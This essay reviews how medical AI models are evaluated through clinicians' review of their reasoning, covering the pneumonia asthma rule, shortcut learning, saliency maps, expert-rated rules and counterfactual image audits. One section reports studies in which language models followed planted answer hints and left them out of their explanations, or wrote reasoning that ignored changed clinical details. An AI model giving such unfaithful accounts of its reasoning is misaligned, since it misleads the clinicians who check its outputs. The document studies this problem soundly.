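Clinicians can rate plausibility directly. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which covers explainable AI, has them score an explanation's relevance to the task, its coherence and its usefulness for action. It recommends using several raters and not adding the scores together. Clinicians cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they don't see the model's calculation. Researchers have to change the input, the model or something else and check whether the explanation and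 the output change to match. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) names faithfulness as the clearest gap in existing methods of grading these models' clinical reasoning.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of learned weights that nobody can interpret directly. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a single weight.

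The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

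The rule that asthma lowers risk improved held-out accuracy because the held-out patients had received the same care as the training patients. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends those 100 to intensive care and 5 die, while 99 of the other 900 die. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for the patients with asthma is perfectly calibrated for them. A model that predicts 20%, roughly their risk at home, overstates the recorded deaths fourfold and scores worse. If the hospital then uses the first model to choose whom to send home, it sends the patients with asthma home as low-risk cases. They lose the treatment that kept their death rate at 5%, and about 20 of them die.

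The score measured how well the model predicted deaths under usual care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. Testing the model at a second hospital might not expose the problem, since that hospital probably hurries patients with asthma into intensive care too. A clinician can immediately reject the rule that asthma lowers risk, knowing that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous and that hospitals treat such patients urgently.

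The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They assumed the neural networks had also learned it, and they knew ways to repair that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment.

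Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a method meant to be accurate and readable. The method gives each input a curve that converts its value, such as an age or temperature, into risk points. The model adds the points, including some for pairs of inputs, and turns the total into a probability. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise a patient's risk from an average of about 10% to about 23%. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

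The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could remove its curve or redraw it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also caused these patterns, but wanted to investigate before editing either curve.

### Shortcuts, and odd reasons that are right

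A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data but has no lasting medical connection to it. The asthma rule is a shortcut because asthma is linked to survival only as long as the intensive treatment continues. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes how treatment devices create shortcuts. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain, and a model can learn to detect the drain. It will do badly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts, including the ink that surgeons draw on skin, the make of an MRI scanner and the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Networks can also use cues in an image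 that people cannot see.

A reason that seems odd to a reviewer can also be correct. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, trained on 195,901 patients, to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. A physician might well reject this pattern, since people who visit a hospital that often are usually very ill. But many of these patients were on dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, and came in once or twice a week. They were getting regular care as outpatients and were less likely to be admitted. A reviewer who removed the pattern would probably have made the model worse.

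Some reasons are harder to classify. The pneumonia model lowered its estimate of a patient's risk when the record had no result for blood urea, a marker of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The missing result is useful evidence, but it would stop being useful if a hospital began testing everyone.

### What the argument for reviewing reasons assumes

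A developer who offers clinicians' approval of a model's reasons as evidence that the model works assumes that the explanation shows what the model uses, that clinicians can tell a spurious reason from a sound one, and that a model with sound reasons will keep working on new patients. The pneumonia case makes the argument look strong because the rule was readable and most doctors would notice its flaw. Researchers have since tested these assumptions on other kinds of model, with much less encouraging results.

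### Do explanations show what the model uses?

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. Researchers often check heat maps against radiologists' markings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then checked whether the hottest point of the map lay inside the area radiologists had outlined for 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The point was inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one classifier and 38.1% for the other. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, marked one inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

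*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared heat maps with a simple baseline, a single picture made by averaging the outlines of collapsed lungs from many patients and used for every new patient. The baseline scored 0.142 for overlap with radiologists' outlines, as well as or better than most heat maps. The best heat map scored 0.224, and a model trained specifically to draw the outlines scored 0.404.

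Results are better for some tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the tumour 91% of the time.

All these comparisons measure plausibility. A heat map that misses the lesion may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model uses something else. The human standard can also be weak. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heat maps with where radiologists looked. Each radiologist's gaze was only slightly closer to colleagues' gaze on the same X-ray than to a general tendency to look at the centre.

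To test faithfulness, Chapagai and colleagues replaced each classifier's trained final layer with random weights. The heat maps changed almost completely, so they did depend on what the classifiers had learned. For one classifier the link is exact. It divides the X-ray into a 10 by 10 grid, gives each square a value for each disease, and computes

score = constant + average of the 100 values

The heat map colours the squares with positive values, so it correctly shows where the evidence for the disease lies, but not what that evidence is. A bright square over the heart could reflect the heart's size, a pacemaker or the exposure of the film.

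Other heat maps fail more seriously. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays used to estimate how mature a child's bones are. They pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty, and a model trained on these images learned to use the tag. Four heat-map methods highlighted the tag fairly well, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map showing only the tag. But when a model that did not use the tag was given tagged images, the similarities were still 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot be sure that the model relies on it. When the planted shortcut was a slight blur in the background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

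Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which makes the problem worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training makes these explanations plausible by default but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, then the newest versions. To each question, they added a line that named one option as correct. When that option was wrong, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the original questions correctly. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A physician reading an explanation that left out the hint would have found medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

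In another test, the researchers blanked out one step of the model's stated reasoning at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hints provide, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one may not change it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in medical questions. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, most of them small, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the written reasoning. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%, so keeping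 the answer was often reasonable. The evidence of unfaithfulness is that the reasoning did not mention the new detail. In a separate test, corrupting the reasoning text had almost no effect on accuracy.

A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

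Readable models like Caruana's avoid the difficulty because they calculate their predictions directly from the curves they display. But the curves show only associations with death or survival in the data, and Caruana and colleagues warn that some would change shape if a related input were added or removed.

### Can clinicians recognise a bad reason?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound and others relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

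| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to clearly reject the flawed model, though all three lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. Participants rejected it only when they received both a warning and scores showing how strongly the model depended on particular concepts, including the shortcut. The researchers had to know what to look for before they could compute the shortcut's score. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But it evaluates explanation methods, and reviewers may not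 notice every signal that a method picks up.

The participants were not clinicians, and classifying dog breeds is not a medical task. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They worked in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Half saw heat maps along with the AI's predictions.

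*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written by Malcom and Smith for the University of Michigan, reports the results of a study by a team there. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not restore the lost accuracy, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

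The clinicians may not have understood that a highlighted bone meant the model had a bad reason for its prediction, or they may have noticed and followed the prediction anyway, as people often do with a machine's advice. The researchers had also asked them to diagnose patients, not to check the model. A reviewer who had more time and was asked directly about the model's reasons might do better, but the trial doesn't show whether that is true.

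Later studies mostly measure how well doctors diagnose with and without explanations.

- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found an accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Explanations helped 34 of the dermatologists, made 20 worse and left 22 unchanged.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.
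- In the lung cancer study, heat maps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they always read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain may come from looking twice.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites the best evidence that explanations can be useful, a study of lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than radiologists with the AI's output alone, and they were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This modest gain in diagnosis doesn't show that doctors would catch a model that relies on a shortcut.

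Clinicians can also reject a model because its explanation is poor. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed heat maps from a model that diagnoses distal myopathy, a disease that weakens the muscles of the hands and feet. They complained that the highlights were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Their complaints about the heat maps may have been right, but poor heat maps are weak evidence that the model's diagnoses are wrong.

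### Do sound reasons hold up at another hospital?

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible heat map indicates a correct output when a model is used at a new hospital. They ran their two classifiers on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and each classifier made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases flagged were false alarms, depending on the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat map was on the chest, where a plausible reason should be.

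They then calculated one AUROC for how well this measure separated correct flags from wrong ones, and another for how well the model's own confidence did. The figures below are for the classifier whose maps were closer to radiologists' markings.

| Site | Heat map on the chest | Model's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The maps were useless for spotting false alarms at the first two sites and less useful than the model's confidence at the third. This makes sense because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights a plausible region whether or not the flag is correct. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi concentrated maps tended to accompany correct flags. An error detector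 tuned at NIH therefore worked less well in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

Concentration on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement. A radiologist would consider where in the chest the highlight lies and what is there, but Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to review the maps. Still, the two classifiers performed almost equally well elsewhere, with average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 at Stanford and 0.89 for both in Hanoi, although one classifier's maps matched radiologists' markings far more often. Two classifiers are too few to establish a rule, and this kind of heat map does not suit the second classifier well.

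A model can also fail for a cause unrelated to its reasons. The first classifier detected 42% of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH and less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen at NIH was wrong for them. A radiologist could have found every heat map sensible and still missed this problem, which a test on a local sample would have revealed.

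### Proven accuracy or readable models

Some researchers conclude that hospitals should stop asking for reasons and demand better tests. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019, noting that doctors' own expertise mixes experience, association and theory in ways they cannot always explain, and that medicine relies on many treatments that trials showed to work before anyone understood how. He concluded that a hospital should ask for repeated evidence that a model works, and that asking for reasons may even mislead it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise their argument, an explanation of how a model arrived at an output does not show that the output is true, so it gives a doctor no good ground for accepting that output.

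The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added after the fact, but she and Caruana draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should build models clinicians can read in the first place. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model completely, it could replace the model. Heat maps, she writes, do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

For data in tables, a readable model may be nearly as accurate as an unreadable one. In the readmission study, Caruana's readable model reached an AUROC of 0.783, and the best unreadable one reached 0.784. But the readable model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review one by one. The method also depends on inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age or temperature, unlike single pixels. Clinicians' expectations can also make a model slightly worse. When the researchers replaced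 the pneumonia model's continuous inputs with ranges that medical experts had chosen, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations of model outputs added after the fact. Doctors' accounts of their own decisions often fail to match how they reached them, and people rely on those accounts anyway. An imperfect explanation can still help a doctor predict how an output would change if the patient's readings did. This is a good defence of explanations as a bedside aid but a weaker defence of using them to validate a model, because the reviewer needs to know what the model actually used.

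The asthma rule is the hardest case for those who think accuracy is enough, because reading the rule revealed the danger before it could harm anyone. They can fairly reply that the neural networks accurately predicted deaths under usual care, which was the wrong task, and that a trial in which the model's advice decided who was admitted would have exposed the error. But the project was planning a clinical trial, and in a trial of that kind patients with asthma would have gone home untreated before anyone could count the deaths.

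## Review designed to reveal what a model has learned

Doctors found the asthma rule because they could read it and compare it with what they already knew. Heat maps and fluent explanations rarely allow that comparison, and a clinician who sees one next to the model's answer may simply accept the answer. Two methods instead ask clinicians for their own judgments, which researchers then compare with the model. In one, clinicians estimate how likely a group of patients is to die before they learn how many did. In the other, they describe the differences between two versions of the same image without knowing which version the model considers diseased.

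### Rating risk before seeing the death rates

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, collected clinicians' expectations about a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They built it from 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008 in MIMIC-II, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each case had 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood test results.

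Nobody can review that many patients one by one, so the researchers turned the data into rules. The RuleFit algorithm builds many small decision trees and treats each path through a tree as a rule. A patient meets a rule only if all its conditions hold, for example that the patient is over 75, has a systolic blood pressure below 80 and has a coma score below 10. RuleFit then runs a regression that gives each rule a weight, setting most weights to zero, and predicts a patient's risk from the rules the patient meets. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 kept a nonzero weight. On held-out patients, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

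Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians in San Francisco then rated the rules online. For each rule, they saw only the few inputs it used, with each input's typical value and range in the rule's group beside those for all patients. They rated how much belonging to the group would change a patient's risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", without seeing how many patients in the group had died. Rating all 126 rules took them 41 minutes on average.

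Blinding matters here because a doctor can find a reason for almost any pattern. A clinician who already knew that most patients in a group had survived could probably explain why, and nobody would record any disagreement between what the clinician would have predicted and what happened.

The researchers averaged the ratings and ranked the rules from safest to most dangerous. They ranked them again by actual death rate and subtracted:

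gap = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' rating

A gap of −40 means that the clinicians ranked a group 40 places higher in risk than it ranked by death rate. Most gaps were small. When the researchers sorted the rules into five bins by the clinicians' ratings, the death rate rose from each bin to the next. They then looked closely at the twelve rules with the largest gaps, six in each direction.

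### A coma score with two meanings

One of those rules had a gap of −43. It covered patients with a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a fast heartbeat, good oxygen levels and no sign of kidney trouble. The scale runs from 3 to 15 and measures how well a patient responds by opening the eyes, speaking and moving. Patients who score below 8 barely respond, so the clinicians rated the group as high-risk, but these patients died much less often than the ratings implied.

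The cause was the way scores were recorded for intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe. Staff could not assess these patients' responsiveness, but the database listed them with the lowest possible score. MIMIC-II did not record who was intubated, so the researchers rebuilt the same group of patients from a later release, MIMIC-III, and confirmed the miscoding with the team that maintains the database.

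| Group | Patients | Died in hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coma score below 8, not intubated | 1,236 | 28% |
| Intubated | 6,493 | 19% |
| Both groups together | 7,729 | about 20% |

Intubated patients make up 84% of the combined group, so its death rate is close to theirs. A model that uses only the coma score will therefore underestimate the risk of death for a truly unresponsive patient without a breathing tube. Gennatas and colleagues note that researchers had largely ignored the problem, although the database had more than ten thousand citations by the end of 2018.

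### Oxygen readings that nobody took

Two rules with large gaps in the other direction involved the oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in a patient's arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio suggests healthy lungs. The clinicians rated patients with high ratios as fairly safe, but more of these patients died than the ratings implied.

The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled each blank with the average, 332.60. The two rules applied to patients with ratios above 336.67 and 342.31. These cut-offs are just above the filled-in value, so the rules picked out patients who had a real measurement. About 60% of patients with a recorded ratio were intubated, compared with 6% of those without one.

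Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 4.6% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 13% of those with one. Most of these patients were intubated, so the death rate for the whole group was about 10%. The clinicians had judged what a good ratio indicates about the lungs, and the 4.6% rate fits their judgement, but the model had learned which patients were on a ventilator.

A conventional review of the model's reasons would probably have missed this. The oxygen ratio was the most important input in a random forest that predicted death, and it also best explained the clinicians' ratings. A doctor reviewing a list of the model's top inputs would have seen the ratio in first place and approved. Besides the ratings, the researchers had a clue from Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia model, and Sarah Tan. The two had already noticed that filling in missing ratios with the average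 could mislead a model.

### When the clinicians were wrong

The researchers attributed six of the twelve largest gaps to clinicians misjudging risk. In two rules, the clinicians overestimated the danger of being over about 75 or 80 when the patient's other readings were sound, and ranked these groups 48 and 44 positions too high. In four others, they underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin, which are signs of failing kidneys and liver and are known to predict death. Three more gaps came from the coma score and the oxygen ratio. The researchers gave no cause for the last three, which concerned patients with reduced coma scores and slower heart rates. The miscoding may have contributed, since these groups included patients with the lowest coma scores.

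A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which side is wrong. The researchers could settle the coma-score question only by rebuilding the data and writing to its maintainers.

The survey question is also somewhat ambiguous. A clinician can rate how ill a group of patients is or how many of them will die after hospital treatment, and these ratings would be opposite for the asthma patients in the pneumonia project.

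The method also cannot detect a data problem that matches what clinicians expect. Suppose a hospital orders a lactate test only when doctors are worried about a patient. Clinicians will rate a group with high lactate as high risk, and the group's death rate will also be high, so the gap will be close to zero. The reviewers will not learn how much of the model's prediction depends on the decision to order the test.

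### What happened when the researchers dropped the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also used the gaps to change the model. They removed the rules in steps, starting with the most disputed, and measured the AUROC on three sets of patients.

| Test patients | Effect of dropping the most disputed rules |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out patients from the original data | Worse |
| The same hospital stays after the database team had recoded the inputs | Better |
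| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | Better |

The first result is unsurprising. RuleFit had chosen the rules because they predicted deaths in the original data, and the held-out patients had the same miscoded coma scores and filled-in oxygen ratios, so rules that exploited these recording habits were still useful. Once the recording changed, the old habits no longer helped prediction, but the clinicians' knowledge of physiology still applied.

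When the researchers removed too many rules, keeping only the 53 on which clinicians and data agreed most closely, performance on the newer data fell. A model needs some rules that surprise clinicians a little, and some of those rules are correct.

The ratings also reduced the amount of data the model needed. With only the less disputed rules, performance on the newer data levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 with all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the newer data.

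These results create a problem for developers, who normally choose between versions of a model by held-out accuracy. If the held-out patients come from the same source as the training patients, this test will favour versions that ignore the clinicians' ratings. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate set of patients, ideally from another institution, to decide how much weight to give the ratings. They did not have one themselves, and even their newer patients came from the same Boston hospital.

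### Two later uses in intensive care

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the method on a model for children on ventilators. It predicts whether a child will be off the ventilator 12 hours later and stay off it for at least 48 hours. RuleFit chose 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them in a median of 20 minutes. The researchers also took account of how far the raters agreed with each other:

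disagreement = (model's rank − experts' rank) / standard deviation of the experts' ratings

A nine-place gap on which the experts nearly all agreed scored 31, while an 18-place gap on which they were more divided scored only 22.

The largest disagreement concerned children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them had come off successfully 12 hours later, but the experts ranked the group 43rd of 46 in order of increasing chance of success. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts misread the rule and pictured a child whom doctors already considered ready after 12 hours. The training data were also unrepresentative, because 20% of such cases succeeded in the held-out data and 40% at a second hospital.

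Dropping the three most disputed rules changed the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.814 on held-out patients from the first hospital, and from 0.791 to 0.799 at the second. The pattern matches the Boston results, but Digitale and colleagues say the gain is unlikely to matter clinically. They tested seven versions of the expert-adjusted model and had no data from a third hospital for choosing among them, so 0.799 is the best of seven results on the same test patients. All seven beat the original model at the second hospital, three of them by more than chance would easily explain. The two hospitals belong to the same health system, which may be why the gains were so small. The reviewers found no major errors in the data.

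Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, also had experts review rules, but without blind ratings. Their system monitors heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen second by second in intensive care, and warns of a collapse within the next three hours. Three experts scored 389 rules for how well each fitted clinical knowledge. Fifteen experts then looked at the patients who had triggered the remaining rules and rewrote the rules' conditions.

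The final system had 180 rules, but it is hard to tell how many of the 209 excluded rules the experts rejected. The paper's main criterion excluded a rule only if the experts gave it the lowest score and its accuracy was in the bottom third. That could account for at most 130 of the exclusions. The paper mentions one other criterion, which excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rises and falls, but does not report how many rules it removed.

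On patients from the Boston database, the expert version had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best-tuned version of the original random forest. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert version caught 1,045 of the 2,529 events, against 1,109 for the random forest, and gave a median warning of 20 minutes instead of 40, but its alerts were more often right. The researchers also retuned the thresholds after the experts' changes, so the improvement in F1 score may not be due entirely to the experts.

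This review makes the system easier for clinicians to accept, but it is a weaker test of what the model has learned. An expert who is asked whether a rule fits clinical knowledge will approve a shortcut that looks medically sensible, and would probably have approved the high oxygen ratio.

### Changing an image until the classifier changes its answer

Clinicians can rate a rule about age or blood pressure because they understand what those inputs mean, but they can't interpret a single pixel this way. For image classifiers, researchers can train a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures, to show how an image would have to look for the classifier to give a different answer. The altered picture is called a counterfactual image.

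DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm was an early version of a product that later won approval in Europe. The researchers built the fifth themselves, using the design that won a 2020 competition.

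For each classifier, they trained generators to meet three requirements. The altered image had to look real, which was checked by a second network trained to distinguish generated images from photographs. The classifier's output for the image had to match a requested level, such as a 95% probability of melanoma. The generator also had to turn the altered image back into something close to the original, which kept it from producing a completely different lesion.

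An earlier version of the technique could also change features that the classifier ignores, and a reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on them. DeGrave and colleagues modified the training to discourage this. They also compared two generated images, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant, instead of comparing a generated image with the original photograph. Any blemish that the generator adds to every image should then appear in both.

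Before the main review, they discarded pairs in which an image fell on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold or either of two dermatologists saw visual artifacts. They kept only lesions whose pairs passed for all five classifiers, which left 192 lesions, or 960 pairs.

The two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs separately and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma, listed what differed, and recorded which image had more of each feature. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped those descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could choose from or add to for the remaining pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

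### What the skin-lesion classifiers responded to

The researchers counted how often each feature differed and in which direction. Some images were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying instrument placed on the skin, and the others were ordinary clinical photographs.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Established sign for dermatologists? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | The most common difference for all five, usually towards malignant | Yes |
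| Irregular pigment network | Influenced three classifiers in dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Mainly influenced the competition-style classifier | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | No |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for some classifiers and malignant for others | No |
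| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in photographs | No |

The pink tint often covered the whole picture, which suggests that lighting or camera settings caused it. DeGrave and colleagues tested the tint's effect by digitally shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and rerunning the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy, by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised Scanoma's. Both effects matched what the dermatologists had recorded. A heat map could hardly have revealed these effects, because a tint is everywhere in the image. The test confirms only one feature, and no existing tool could reliably change most of the others, such as the pigment network, without affecting something else.

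Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the photographs. It was most prominent for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have merged skin tone with lighting, so the audit cannot show which one the classifier used. Either would be worrying, because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer will give false alarms, and one that is sensitive to lighting could work less well for people with dark skin, which cameras often handle badly.

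The dermatologists agreed most closely with Scanoma about which image in a pair looked malignant, even though other classifiers were more accurate at detecting melanoma. ModelDerm's agreement with them on dermoscopic images was worse than chance, probably because its makers had trained it only on photographs. ModelDerm tended to treat darker lesions as less dangerous. All five classifiers did poorly on the one set of images that none of them could have seen in training, which included more dark skin and rarer conditions.

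Some mistakes were understandable. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular network, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. Another mistake was partly due to the lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin, which has little to do with cancer.

### What altered images leave out

How often a feature appears in the pairs is only a rough guide to how much it matters to the classifier. The count depends on how many lesions the feature is relevant to, what the generator finds easy to change, and what a dermatologist notices. Both reviewers can miss a faint change that has a large effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues let the reviewers use their own words so that they would not be limited to a fixed list, but acknowledge that people may still miss patterns that only a computer would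 use. The audit also covers only the kinds of images that went into it, so it may miss a shortcut that depends on something rare, such as a sticking plaster beside the lesion.

The number of images still makes this check far more thorough than the ones developers usually do. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that several groups who built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays published one to three heat maps in their evaluations.

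### Google's panel and the eyeliner

DeGrave's generator can change several features of an image at once, and the dermatologist has to separate them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, described a Google method that changes one feature at a time. It has four stages:

1. Train a classifier and test it on held-out images.
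2. Train a generator called StylEx to reproduce the same images, rewarding it when the classifier gives each copy the same answer as the original.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's internal settings, and keep the ones that most often change the classifier's output by more than 0.15.
4. Show a panel of experts what each of these settings does to a set of example images.

Google's panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist (an ophthalmologist for the eye images, a chest radiologist for the X-rays). The specialist described what was changing in the image, and the whole panel then discussed why that change might help the classifier. The panel included social scientists because a pattern in medical images can come from how people live or how hospitals work, and a doctor may mistake it for biology.

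The researchers applied the method to eight classifiers. Some did tasks that doctors also do, such as finding cataracts in photographs of the eye, and these served as a check on the method. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-like streaks in the lens, a textbook sign of cataracts. Other classifiers did tasks that doctors cannot do by eye, such as predicting from a photograph of the outside of the eye whether a person has low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

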